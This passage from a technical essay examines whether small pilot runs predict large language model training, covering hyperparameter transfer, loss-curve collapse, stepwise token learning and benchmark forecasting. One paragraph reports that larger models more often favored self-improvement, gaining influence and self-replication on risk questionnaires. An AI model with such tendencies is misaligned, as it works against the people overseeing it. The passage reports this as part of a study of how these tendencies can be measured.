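where F is what the layer computes. If the additions are random, their sum grows as √L, so α = ½ is enough to keep the total stable at the start of training. The case for α = 1 rests on how the layers learn. When one update changes a layer's weights, part of the effect on its output is proportional to the change and part depends on the change squared. The squared part, relative to the proportional part, scales as L^(α−1). With α = 1 this ratio is the same at every depth. With α = ½ it shrinks by a factor of 8 between 2 and 128 layers, so the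 layers of a deep network respond almost linearly to changes in their weights while those of its shallow pilot do not.

Dey and colleagues call the version with α = 1 CompleteP. Of the four scalings they tested, only CompleteP kept the best learning rate stable from 2 to 128 layers. In models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, it needed 12 percent less compute than µP to reach the same loss at the best shape, and 34 percent less in a 179-layer model. The theory assumes that all models train on the same number of tokens. CompleteP also did best when every model received 20 tokens per parameter, although the learning rate mattered less in that setting.

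*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the rules to batch size, training length, and separate settings for different parts of the network. Its largest runs used 7.2 billion parameters and 143 billion tokens. It also documents the known problem that learning rates tuned at too small a scale are suboptimal for larger models.

Differences in training length are hard to handle largely because of weight decay. AdamW removes a fraction ηλ of each weight at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, so the effect of an update fades after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. When µP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by 16 for a network 16 times as wide, the usual rule multiplies their λ by 16 to keep the fraction constant. With η = 0.0032 and λ = 0.1 at width 256, updates fade after about 3,100 steps at both widths.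 That is almost a third of a 10,000-step pilot run, but about 0.1 percent of the wide network's run if it trains for 256 times as many steps.

To make updates last for the same share of each run, ηλ would have to fall as 1/n² instead of staying constant. Kalra and Barkeshli tried this and found that the best learning rate shifted less with width, but the shape of the loss curve around it changed. They consider the right rule an open question.

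### Tests from 2026

Kalra and Barkeshli also tested which parts of µP matter by comparing it with a standard scaling in which every layer's learning rate falls as 1/n. The two differ in the embedding learning rate, the initial output weights, the learning rate of the normalization layers (which rescale values between other layers) and the attention scaling. They trained models with all 16 combinations of these choices at widths from 128 to 2,048. Keeping the embedding learning rate constant across widths was enough to make the standard scaling match µP. Removing that rule from µP made the loss erratic near the best learning rate, as it is under standard scaling. In the example above, the rule gives an embedding learning rate of 0.0032 instead of 0.0002.

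Training with AdamW may not require the full set of rules, partly because the derivation assumes that changes reinforce each other completely, which never happens in real networks. But Kalra and Barkeshli used only one seed per configuration, one dataset and models of up to about a billion parameters.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, got a less favorable result for µP at larger scale. They worked with mixture-of-experts models and fitted a formula to the best learning rates of four small ones:

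learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35)

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Training on ten times as many tokens lowers the best learning rate by 55 percent, and the original µP has no rule for this effect. The exponent for D is almost the same as the −0.3461 in Marin's rule. Zhou and colleagues then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted learning rate and once with settings they transferred from a 2-billion-parameter model under an extended µP. The models with the fitted rate scored clearly higher on English and Chinese multiple-choice exams throughout training.

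This doesn't show that the µP rule for width is wrong, because the transferred settings also depended on newer rules for weight decay and training length, and for the 12-billion-parameter model on a rule for depth. Any of these could be at fault. Still, the fitted formula worked better for finding one good learning rate for a long run.

Zhou and colleagues also found no benefit from tuning the embedding learning rate separately, which seems to contradict Kalra and Barkeshli. However, the two studies use different standard scalings. If depth grows in step with width n, the parameter count N grows roughly as n³, so Zhou and colleagues' N^(−0.22) scaling amounts to about n^(−0.67). The learning rate then falls more slowly than it would under 1/n scaling, so the embedding layer in their models may never have had too low a learning rate.

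### When settings transfer but networks differ

A learning rate can transfer from a narrow network to a wide one even when the size of their internal values changes with width. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, studied models that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text. The usual check on µP is to train networks of several widths for a few steps and see whether their internal values stay the same size. Every scaling tried on the hybrids failed this check. Yet the original µP kept the same best learning rate at widths 256, 512 and 1,024 in all seven architectures compared. Rules that other researchers had derived specifically for state-space layers transferred less well. Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that a pilot and its target resemble each other internally.

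Yang and colleagues point out that tuning hyperparameters on a small network would be useless if it resembled the large network too closely, because developers train the large network to compute something better. The method helps only if, as width increases, the best hyperparameters stop changing while the network's function is still changing. Experiments show that this happens at some widths, but Yang and colleagues had no explanation for it. Hayou has since proved that learning rates transfer across width, but for linear networks, which are much simpler than language models.

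A large network can train in exactly the same way as a small one, but then its extra units add nothing. In *μpscaling Small Models*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) copy every hidden unit of a small network k times and divide the copies' outgoing weights by k. For Adam, they leave the embedding learning rate unchanged and divide the hidden and output learning rates by k, as in µP. They prove that the wide network then computes the same function as the small one at every training step, given the same data. All copies of a unit receive the same updates, so they stay identical. To make use of the extra units, Ma and colleagues have to add random noise to the weights, after which the two networks can train differently.

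µP thus keeps the size of updates comparable across widths, and in practice this often lets developers reuse hyperparameters. It does not guarantee that a finite network will form the same internal structures as its pilot, or form them at the same time. Vyas and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that infinite-width theory may help explain how networks come to have induction heads, the word-copying attention patterns mentioned earlier. But their evidence on internal values consists mostly of averages and distributions over many units, and their language models kept the same number of layers and attention heads as they grew wider. A frontier model has more of both than its pilots, and it trains for longer. If a structure depends on a few heads, it could form earlier, later or not at all in the larger model, even with every update at the size that µP prescribes.

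## Do the loss curves of small and large models have the same shape?

A loss curve shows a model's loss at each point in training. On the same axes, the curves of small and large models look different. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* that language models improve quickly at first and then slow down abruptly. Larger models slow down at a lower loss and improve faster afterwards. But after a simple rescaling, the curves can coincide almost exactly, which researchers call loss-curve collapse. If collapse held at the frontier, a developer could use pilot runs to forecast the loss at every stage of the target run, and would notice sooner if the run went wrong.

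Whether the loss curves collapse onto one another depends on how long each model trains. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks of different widths on the same number of tokens, the curves agreed at first and then separated. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for mixture-of-experts models in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, with the larger models reaching a lower final loss. But developers normally train larger models on more tokens, and then the curves can agree for the whole run.

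### Rescaling the curves

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters. All had three blocks of layers and differed only in width, from 768 to 2,048. One set learned to predict small greyscale images pixel by pixel, and another to predict the next character in records of chess games. A third set, of simpler networks without attention, learned an artificial mathematical function. All three sets used µP, which keeps the size of updates comparable across widths.

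Each model trained for its compute-optimal length, meaning the number of tokens at which no other model size would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. To find that length, Qiu and colleagues first trained every size with a constant learning rate and five seeds. They then rescaled each loss curve:

ℓ(x) = (L(xT) − L₀) / (L(T) − L₀)

Here T is the model's training length in tokens, x is the fraction of training completed, and L₀ is the estimated loss floor. The numerator is the reducible loss at that point in training, and the denominator is the same run's final reducible loss. A value of 1.5 means the reducible loss is still 50 percent above its final value. The rescaled curves for all model sizes nearly coincided, as long as L₀ was close to the fitted floor.

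Qiu and colleagues compare two quantities to judge how closely the rescaled curves agree. The collapse deviation, Δ(x), is the standard deviation of ℓ(x) over all model sizes and seeds, divided by its mean. The noise floor, σ(x), is the standard deviation of the reducible loss over seeds of a single size, also divided by its mean. With a constant learning rate, Δ was about as large as σ for most of training, so the differences between the rescaled curves came mainly from the seeds. With a learning rate that decayed to zero, Δ fell below σ, an effect they call supercollapse. In some cases this lasted for the whole second half of training.

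### Why model size cancels out

With a constant learning rate, the average loss curves on the image task closely fit a sum of two power laws:

L(t, p) = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

This is the Chinchilla formula in different notation, where t is the number of tokens seen so far, p is the number of parameters, and the units absorb the constants A and B. With a constant learning rate, the formula describes the whole run as well as its end, because every point in the run is also the end of a shorter run.

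Compute is about 6tp, so on a fixed budget a model with 1 percent more parameters gets 1 percent fewer tokens. The parameter term then falls by ν percent of its value, and the token term rises by μ percent of its value. At the compute-optimal length T these two changes cancel:

μ · T^(−μ) = ν · p^(−ν)

At the end of training, the token term is therefore r = ν/μ times the parameter term, whatever the size of the model. After a fraction x of training, the token term is x^(−μ) times its final value, while the parameter term is the same throughout. The rescaled curve is

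ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)) / (r p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

and it no longer contains the model size.

The original Chinchilla exponents are μ = 0.28 and ν = 0.34, so r is 1.21. A tenth of the way through training, x^(−μ) is 1.91 and

ℓ(0.1) = (1.21 × 1.91 + 1) / 2.21 = 1.50

A small model that ends with a reducible loss of 1.0 should have 1.5 after a tenth of training, and a large one that ends with 0.5 should have 0.75. In the earlier worked extrapolation, the target run had a floor of 1.70 and a forecast final loss of 2.125. Its reducible loss would be 0.425 at the end and 0.64 after a tenth of training, so the developer should expect a total loss of about 2.34 at that stage if the learning rate is constant.

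The cancellation works only if training length grows with model size in the right proportion. Suppose the largest model in a ladder trains on 45 percent more tokens than the balance requires. Its final reducible loss is only 0.14 percent higher than the best that could have been achieved with the same compute, a difference too small to notice among the differences between seeds. But its rescaled curve is 1.6 percent too low at the 10 percent mark. Qiu and colleagues saw this effect in the chess models when they made training length grow as p^1.2 instead of p^1.02. The rescaled curves of the simpler networks were just as sensitive to the learning rate. When they used the same learning rate at every width instead of following µP, the curves separated even at small sizes where the final losses were almost identical.

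Qiu and colleagues also prove that the curves can collapse only if the best reducible loss at each compute budget follows a power law, although the proof doesn't cover learning rates that reach zero at the end of a run. So if the pilots' curves collapse, that is some evidence for the scaling law, but only over the pilots' range of sizes. If the loss contains more than two power-law terms, the theory predicts that the curves will collapse only approximately, and more closely as models grow.

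### Learning-rate decay and noise

Most developers lower the learning rate during training, and the resulting curves don't fit a sum of two power laws. They still collapse, and Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simple model of noise. Each update is slightly wrong because it depends on a random batch of data, and these errors raise the loss by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the gradient. In the experiments, the ratio of that variance to the reducible loss depended on x but hardly on model size. Changing the schedule therefore multiplies the curves of all sizes by about the same factor at each x, so they change shape together. With one fitted constant, this noise model predicted the image models' loss curves well across several schedules, sizes and training lengths.

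The tighter agreement in supercollapse has a statistical cause. Let ψ(x) be the percentage by which one run's reducible loss at x lies above or below the average over seeds. Dividing the curve by the run's own final reducible loss leaves a fluctuation of about ψ(x) − ψ(1). If the two terms have the same spread σ and a correlation of ρ, the spread of the difference is

σ · √(2(1 − ρ))

The division doesn't change the spread when the correlation is 0.5, but reduces it to 0.45σ when the correlation is 0.9. At the higher correlation, a run with above-average loss at x usually still has above-average loss at the end, so the division cancels the deviation common to both points.

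Learning-rate decay raises this correlation because late updates are too small to add much new noise. The noise model predicts that Δ is proportional to the square root of the product of the current learning rate and the share of the run's total learning rate that remains. Between the 80 and 95 percent points of a run, the remaining training shrinks to a quarter of its length. This halves Δ if the learning rate is constant, but cuts it to an eighth if the learning rate decays linearly to zero, because the learning rate then falls to a quarter and the remaining total to a sixteenth. The measured deviations followed this rule closely.

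Supercollapse is a comparison between loss curves from different model sizes, each divided by its own final loss, and curves from different seeds that have not been divided this way. Dividing each seed's curve by its own final loss would shrink the spread between seeds too. Supercollapse therefore means that model size adds very little to the variation that remains after rescaling, not that a model with 10 million parameters and one with 80 million are more alike than two seeds of the same model. The division also removes the uncertainty about the final loss, which is usually what a developer most wants to forecast.

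### Celerity and Llama 2

Qiu and colleagues used tiny models that differed only in width, with no weight decay. When they varied depth in the chess models instead, a small shift between the curves remained. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues tested language models of more realistic size in *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), changing width, depth, learning rate, batch size and weight decay together, as developers do in practice.

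They found that three things control the shape of the rescaled curve. One is the learning-rate schedule. Another is the number of training tokens per parameter, since models with more tokens per parameter make most of their progress early and then flatten out. The third is the AdamW timescale:

τ = 1/(ηλS) = B/(ηλD)

Here η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay, S the number of steps, B the batch size in tokens and D the number of training tokens. τ is the share of the run that an update lasts before fading. In the earlier µP example, τ was almost a third for the narrow network but 0.1 percent for the wide one, so µP alone would probably not make their curves collapse.

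With a constant learning rate, a run with a small τ improves quickly at first but ends with a higher loss, because the weights average over too few updates to smooth out the noise. When the learning rate decays, the loss of a small-τ run drops more near the end. Bergsma and colleagues varied τ by changing the learning rate, the weight decay and the batch size in turn, and runs with the same τ had very similar loss curves regardless of which setting had changed.

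Meta's Llama 2 models don't collapse. Meta trained all the sizes on about 2 trillion tokens, which is 286 tokens per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 29 for the one with 70 billion. Bergsma and colleagues derive a version of the collapse formula for this situation, assuming that the exponents for parameters and tokens are equal:

ℓ(x) = (1 + v^(−a) x^(−a)) / (1 + v^(−a))

The exponent a is about 0.35, and v is the number of tokens per parameter divided by the optimal number, which is roughly 20. After a tenth of training, the formula gives 1.58 for the largest Llama 2 model and 1.35 for the smallest. The models also differed in τ, which separates their curves further.

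Bergsma and colleagues then trained a family called Celerity, with models of 300, 500 and 900 million and 1.8 and 3.9 billion parameters. They trained it in three bands, at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter, and gave every model in a band the same τ and the same linear decay of the learning rate to zero. At 80 tokens per parameter the curves collapsed tightly. The curves for loss on held-out text also collapsed for four of the sizes, apart from the first few checkpoints. At 20 tokens per parameter the curves differed slightly at the start. They attributed this to the warm-up, a period of rising learning rate that took up a larger share of some runs than others.

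Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment by dividing each curve by its final loss, without subtracting a floor. According to the derivation above, curves divided this way shouldn't align. With a floor of 1.70, for example, two models with final losses of 2.70 and 2.20 would, after a tenth of training, have losses 1.18 and 1.11 times their final values, a gap of about 6 percent. Qiu and colleagues did find that using a wrong floor breaks the collapse. Bergsma and colleagues leave the discrepancy to future work, so for now the theory explains the small models better than it explains Celerity.

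Matching τ also makes sense only for optimizers with weight decay, which Marin's lacks. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, propose a more general control, the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights. They fitted a law for loss curves to runs with ordinary optimizers, then used it to predict the loss curves of runs that held the weights at a fixed size, as Marin's do. The predictions were accurate when the law used this ratio, but the error was 12.9 times as large when it used the learning rate alone.

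### The fault in the 1.8-billion-parameter run

Celerity also provides the best example of collapse exposing a fault. When Bergsma and colleagues trained the 1.8-billion-parameter model on 424 billion tokens, its training loss began to rise, but this was visible only after 90 percent of training, and only in a smoothed curve. Comparison with the rescaled curve of the 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had started to drift from it at about 60 percent, some 127 billion tokens earlier.

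That date made the cause much easier to find. The drift had begun when the team restarted the job on a different allocation of computers, not near the end of the run, when repetitive data might have been the cause. The team then trained with several batch sizes and measured how far each run strayed from the reference. They traced the drift to a numerical error in the code that computes the loss, which occurred only when the computers processed the data in pieces of certain sizes. After fixing it, the team restarted from a point before the drift, and the new run followed the reference closely.

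The small model never had the fault, but it was useful because it showed how the loss should have behaved. Much of the benefit came from working out when the problem began, after the team already knew about it. A team that made the comparison during the run could have acted sooner, but the rescaling requires the final loss, which isn't available until the run ends.

Bergsma and colleagues consider two ways to estimate the final loss. The first uses a scaling law fitted to smaller models, but a 1 percent error in the estimate moves the whole rescaled curve by 1 percent, which may look like a fault. The second, which they used and call early-align, chooses the final loss that makes the curve between 25 and 50 percent of training best fit the small model's curve. Early-align does not rely on the scaling law, but it cannot detect a fault that raises the loss by a constant percentage from the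 25 percent mark onwards. The estimated final loss would be too high by that same percentage, so the curve would appear to fit. A developer could catch such a fault by using both methods and checking whether they agree.

The same alignment can help forecast the final loss of a healthy run. In a separate experiment, Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for the rescaled curve to models with 111 million parameters, then used it to choose the weight decay for larger models from partly completed runs. They could pick a nearly optimal value after 30 percent of training at 1.7 billion parameters and after 10 percent at 3.3 billion. Choosing the run with the lowest current loss worked at first for the larger model but failed for the smaller one, because runs with different τ have differently shaped curves and can overtake each other. The formula's forecasts were poor for one run with a very large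 batch size, whose loss was noisy for the first 60 percent of training.

A run can depart from the reference curve without the model getting worse. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger Celerity models drifted from the common curve late in training because their training loss improved more than expected, while their loss on held-out text stayed in line with the team's projection. An unequal warm-up or a brief spike in the loss can also move a run off the curve. A departure shows that the run differs from the pilots in some way, and the developer then has to find out how and whether it matters.

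### Image models

In *ABRA* (August 2026), Chickering, Lin and colleagues at Luma AI extended the result to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained a family of these models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters at a constant learning rate. They compared the loss curves over the first 200 image tokens per parameter, which they estimate to be the compute-optimal training length for such models. After rescaling, the curves of six models followed the same path. The deviation between sizes fell to the noise floor within the first 15 percent of training and stayed at or below it.

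This makes it less likely that collapse is specific to next-token prediction. But the test is easier to pass for image models than for language models, because the training loss of image models is extremely noisy and a high noise floor can hide real differences between sizes. Over 10,000 steps of the 250-million-parameter run, the variation between batches was four to seven times as large as the improvement in reducible loss. Chickering and colleagues had to smooth the curves before comparing them. They repeated only the three smallest models, up to 250 million parameters, with four seeds each. For the larger models, they showed that the curves match visually but did not measure the match against the noise.

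Loss curves can collapse even when models are not close to compute-optimal, so Chickering and colleagues are wrong to conclude from the collapse that their models are compute-optimal or nearly so. Qiu and colleagues prove that the curves also collapse if every model trains for the same multiple of its optimal length, and the curves of the Celerity models collapsed at 80 and 234 tokens per parameter, about 4 and 12 times the usual optimum for language models. Curves can collapse because a developer has made the same mistake at every model size. Collapse is a good test of whether a recipe scales consistently, but a developer needs other experiments to find out whether the recipe is the best one.

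### How much a match can show

Every rescaled curve ends at exactly 1, so Δ is zero at the end of training by definition and small just before it. Only the earlier part of the curve can provide evidence that the shapes match, and even if they match perfectly there, the forecast of the final loss can still be bad. If a target run's reducible loss were 10 percent higher than forecast throughout training, dividing by its actual final value would remove the error completely. Developers therefore have to test the shape of the curve and its final level separately.

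The shape is also not very specific to the model. Bergsma and colleagues compared Celerity with their earlier models, which had a different data mix, vocabulary, activation function and context length (the amount of text a model reads at once). The curves still roughly coincided at similar τ and the same number of tokens per parameter. A reference curve may therefore remain useful to a developer after a moderate change of recipe. For safety research, however, a matching curve is weak evidence that a pilot and its target have learned the same things, because models trained on different data can have nearly the same curve.

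Runs with nearly identical loss curves can also have very different weights. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters several times from the same initial weights, on the same data in the same order, but with very different learning rates. They kept the overall size of the weights proportional to the learning rate. The losses differed by only about 0.002 on average, compared with 0.011 when they changed the seed for the initial weights and 0.016 when they changed the seed for the data order. The loss curves alone would therefore not have revealed the large difference in the size of the weights. This isn't evidence that the models' internal mechanisms differed, because networks that differ mainly in the size of their weights may still work in much the same way.

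Nobody has shown publicly that collapse holds at the frontier. The largest Celerity run used about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly 1/23,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Bergsma and colleagues also made only one pass over the data and kept the data mix constant, whereas Marin changed its mix during its largest run. The pilots' curve would be a fair reference for a run like Marin's only if the pilots made the same change at the same fraction of training.

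The loss at each point on the curve is an average over many tokens. A fault that affects most of them, as the numerical error did, will move the run's loss away from the reference curve, but a new ability that improves predictions on only a few tokens may not noticeably change the loss.

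## What can a predictable average loss hide?

Suppose a behavior matters for a model's predictions on one token in a million, and the model acquires it partway through training. On those tokens the loss falls by 3 nats (the nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one, as it usually is in this field). That multiplies the probability of the right token by about 20, for instance from 4 to 80 percent, so the model goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. Yet the average loss over all text falls by only

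3 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.000003 nats

Marin forecast the loss of its largest Delphi run to within 0.2 percent. On a loss of 2.5 nats, an error of that size is 0.005 nats, more than 1,600 times the behavior's effect on the loss. The forecast would have looked just as accurate if the model had never acquired the behavior. A more precise forecast wouldn't help much, because changing only the seed shifted the loss by at least 0.011 nats in Liu and colleagues' small models.

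If a behavior matters on only one token in a million, Delphi's 600 billion training tokens would still contain 600,000 examples of it, which may be enough to learn from. A thousand such behaviors would together lower the average loss by 0.003 nats, still less than the forecast error. A single behavior would have to matter on one token in 600 to match that error. A low loss suggests that a model has learned many rare things, but it gives almost no information about which ones.

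### How abrupt steps add up to a smooth curve

The average can also hide how suddenly a model learns. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) saw small networks abruptly learn parts of a task, such as each digit of a five-digit sum. They speculated that large models go through such changes all the time and that a smooth loss curve is the average of many of them.

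Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed how this could produce a power law. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that each token depends on at most one skill, and that models learn the most common skills first. The share of tokens that depend on the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). After the model has learned n skills, its reducible loss is proportional to the combined share of the skills it still lacks:

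Σ k^(−(α+1)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−α) / α

This is a power law in n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the reducible loss also falls as a power law in model size.

The steps in the loss soon become too small to see. Learning the n-th skill removes about α/n of the remaining reducible loss. With α = 0.34, the Chinchilla exponent for parameters, the tenth skill removes about 3 percent of what is left and the 10,000th about 0.003 percent.

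Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, a small network had to tell whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss followed a power law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured how much averaging smooths these drops in a similar experiment with 64 tasks. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for the median task.

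A smooth average loss is therefore compatible with abrupt learning but isn't evidence of it. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out that step-like learning of individual features can add up to any decreasing curve, depending on when the steps happen. A power law needs a particular spread of learning times. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) derive such a case for two-layer networks in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*.

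Frequency alone doesn't determine what a network learns first. Minniti and colleagues estimate the time to learn a skill as

T ∝ κ / p

where p is the share of examples that need the skill and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. They built some tasks on top of simpler ones and varied how often each kind appeared. When the two were about equally common, the networks learned the simpler tasks first. When the harder tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of those first. A pilot with a different data mix from the target run could therefore acquire the same skills in a different order.

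The account fits real language models only roughly. If the time to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p, an exponent of 0.34 for parameters implies one of 0.34/1.34 = 0.25 for training length, but Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the account usually underestimates this exponent. Michaud and colleagues found that, in language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Those tokens may depend on several skills, or learning may be gradual. Without repeated seeds, the researchers couldn't rule out that some sudden drops were noise.

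### When the model learns each token

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on real text, with more than 110 training runs of models from 290 million to 6 billion parameters. One run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. Another 50 trained a 290-million-parameter model on different amounts of data, and 60 trained models of different sizes on 10 billion tokens each.

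They recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation text, always in its context, and fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

loss(a) ≈ loss after learning + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

Here a is the point in training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1. Δ is the total fall in loss, λ is how abrupt the fall is, and τ is its midpoint, which they call the token's learning time. The rate at which the loss falls is then a pulse centered on τ. Wang and colleagues shifted all the pulses so that their centers lined up, and averaged them into one shared pulse g. If p(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ, the average loss should fall at a rate of about

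∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

This amounts to placing a copy of the same pulse at every token's learning time and adding up the copies.

The result closely matched the measured rate, whether a was the point in training, the amount of training data, or the size of the model. Early and late tokens had pulses of nearly the same shape, and the learning times roughly followed a power law. On this account, the shape of the loss curve depends mainly on how many tokens the model learns at each stage.

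The match is partly guaranteed, because if the S-curves fit the individual tokens well, their average has to reproduce the average loss. The stronger evidence is that one shared pulse can replace all the separate ones. But an S-curve with a low λ also fits a gradual decline, and averaging many noisy pulses removes differences between them, so similar averages don't prove that the model learns every token abruptly. The learning times also come from the same runs whose loss they reconstruct, so the method explains a loss curve after the run but doesn't forecast one. If a token's loss hasn't started to fall, its curve so far doesn't indicate when it will.

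Experiments that change the data are more convincing. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on equal numbers of arithmetic problems of ten lengths. It learned the short problems first, and its average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. In another experiment, they resumed training on these problems but gave more weight to the ones the model was about to learn. The model reached the target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, mostly because it learned problems earlier. On real text, a similar change to the training data made the validation loss of a 290-million-parameter model fall 11 percent faster.

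Learning times therefore depend on the data mix as well as the skill, but the order of learning is more stable. When Wang and colleagues trained on two different mixes of the arithmetic problems, the order in which the model learned individual problems correlated at 0.87 between the runs. The agreement was weaker for problems learned late. In the real-text runs, the tokens learned late were disproportionately code and explicit reasoning, along with rare words and tokens that depend on distant context. If agreement is also weaker for late tokens in real text, a pilot would be least reliable at predicting the order of the skills that matter most for advanced abilities.

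### Gaps between kinds of text

An average also combines kinds of text on which models improve at different rates. Suppose one kind makes up 1 percent of the test text and has a forecast loss close to the overall average. If the target run's loss on it is 20 percent higher than forecast, that error raises the overall average by only about 0.2 percent.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied these differences with 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. They divide the loss on one kind of text by the loss on a baseline and fit a power law to the ratio:

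G(F) = γ · F^(Δβ)

F is compute, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the baseline's scaling exponent minus the other text's. The gap narrows if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive, even though the loss on both texts may be falling smoothly.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, the gaps mostly narrowed as compute increased. At the lowest compute, models trained on openly licensed text had a 29 percent higher loss on the humanities than on science and mathematics, but the difference was within 5 percent at 10²⁰ FLOPs. Results for written English from different countries were mixed. With every tenfold increase in compute, the gap between Canadian and American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percent, the gap between Singaporean and American English hardly changed, and the gap between Sri Lankan and American English widened by 0.5 to 0.9 percent. Models trained on the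 openly licensed text did worse on Singaporean than on Nigerian English at low compute but better above 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so a developer who looked only at the smaller models would have predicted the wrong order for the larger ones.

Most of these changes came from model size. When Held and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens, the gaps between countries stayed almost constant. A short run of a large model might therefore predict such gaps better than a full run of a small one, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single very small model.

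They also gave the models questions that Anthropic had written to detect risky tendencies, and measured the probability of the risky answers. Models trained with more compute were more likely to favor self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. Answers that favored scheming or resisting correction stayed about as likely or became less likely. This is mildly reassuring about pretraining, but the probability of an answer on a questionnaire is a weak guide to how a model will act, and later training can change both the answers and the behavior.

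Extrapolating the formula is also risky because it has no loss floor. If two kinds of text have different floors, the ratio of their losses eventually levels off at the ratio of the floors, so a gap that narrows among the pilots may never close. Held and colleagues' largest models used about one five-millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

### What finer measurements recover

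A researcher who knows which behavior to look for can average the loss over only the tokens where it matters, using 1,000 examples. If the loss on single examples varies with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average is accurate to about 0.1 nats, so a fall of 3 nats is easy to detect. Running this test at every checkpoint takes almost no compute.

More detailed losses can also improve forecasts of test scores. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to forecast a language model's scores on 66 tests from the first fifth of its training run. The network's inputs are the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens and the model's test scores so far. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which converts average loss into a score with an S-curve, was off by 3.56 points even when given the true future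 loss.

However, about 90 percent of the improvement came from using past scores and a more flexible model, and only about 10 percent came from the token losses. Adding the average loss to the past scores didn't help. The method also needs a test for each ability and some early scores on that test.

Even the loss on a single token can conceal a sudden change if the token depends on several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA that can find such changes without anyone naming the skill first. It splits each change in a token's loss into parts that come from the weights moving in particular directions:

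change in loss ≈ Σ (slope of the loss along a direction) × (movement of the weights along it)

with a correction for curvature. It then groups tokens whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction. In a 9-million-parameter model that was learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a one. At most 51 percent of any group involved a carry. POLCA found a group in which 97 percent did. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, it found groups that matched grammatical constructions.

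So a researcher doesn't always need to name a skill in advance, but the text under study has to contain examples of it. Kangaslahti and colleagues analyzed 12,600 tokens of Wikipedia text, which would almost certainly include no example of a behavior that matters on one token in a million. Even Hu and colleagues' 256,000 tokens would probably include none. POLCA takes a lot of compute to run on larger samples, and it also needs many closely spaced checkpoints and compute-intensive calculations of curvature. To find a behavior that nobody has thought to test for, a researcher would have to search a very large amount of text and then recognize what a group of a few dozen tokens had in common.

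## Do small runs predict abilities and the effects of data choices?

Developers measure abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy is harder to forecast than loss because small models often do no better than guessing on a difficult benchmark, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate to larger models.

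### From compute to accuracy in two steps

Marin used its Delphi models to forecast scores on three benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). Below about 10²¹ FLOPs, accuracy stays near chance, so Marin starts with a smoother score. For multiple-choice questions, this is the log-probability that the model gives to each option. For tasks where the model writes its own answer, it is

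bits per byte = −log₂ p(correct answer | question) / length of the answer in bytes

Marin fits a trend of this score against compute on the small Delphi models and extends it to the target. It then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted score into accuracy. Most of the small Delphi models fall on the flat bottom of that curve, so Marin fits the curve to models from outside the ladder.

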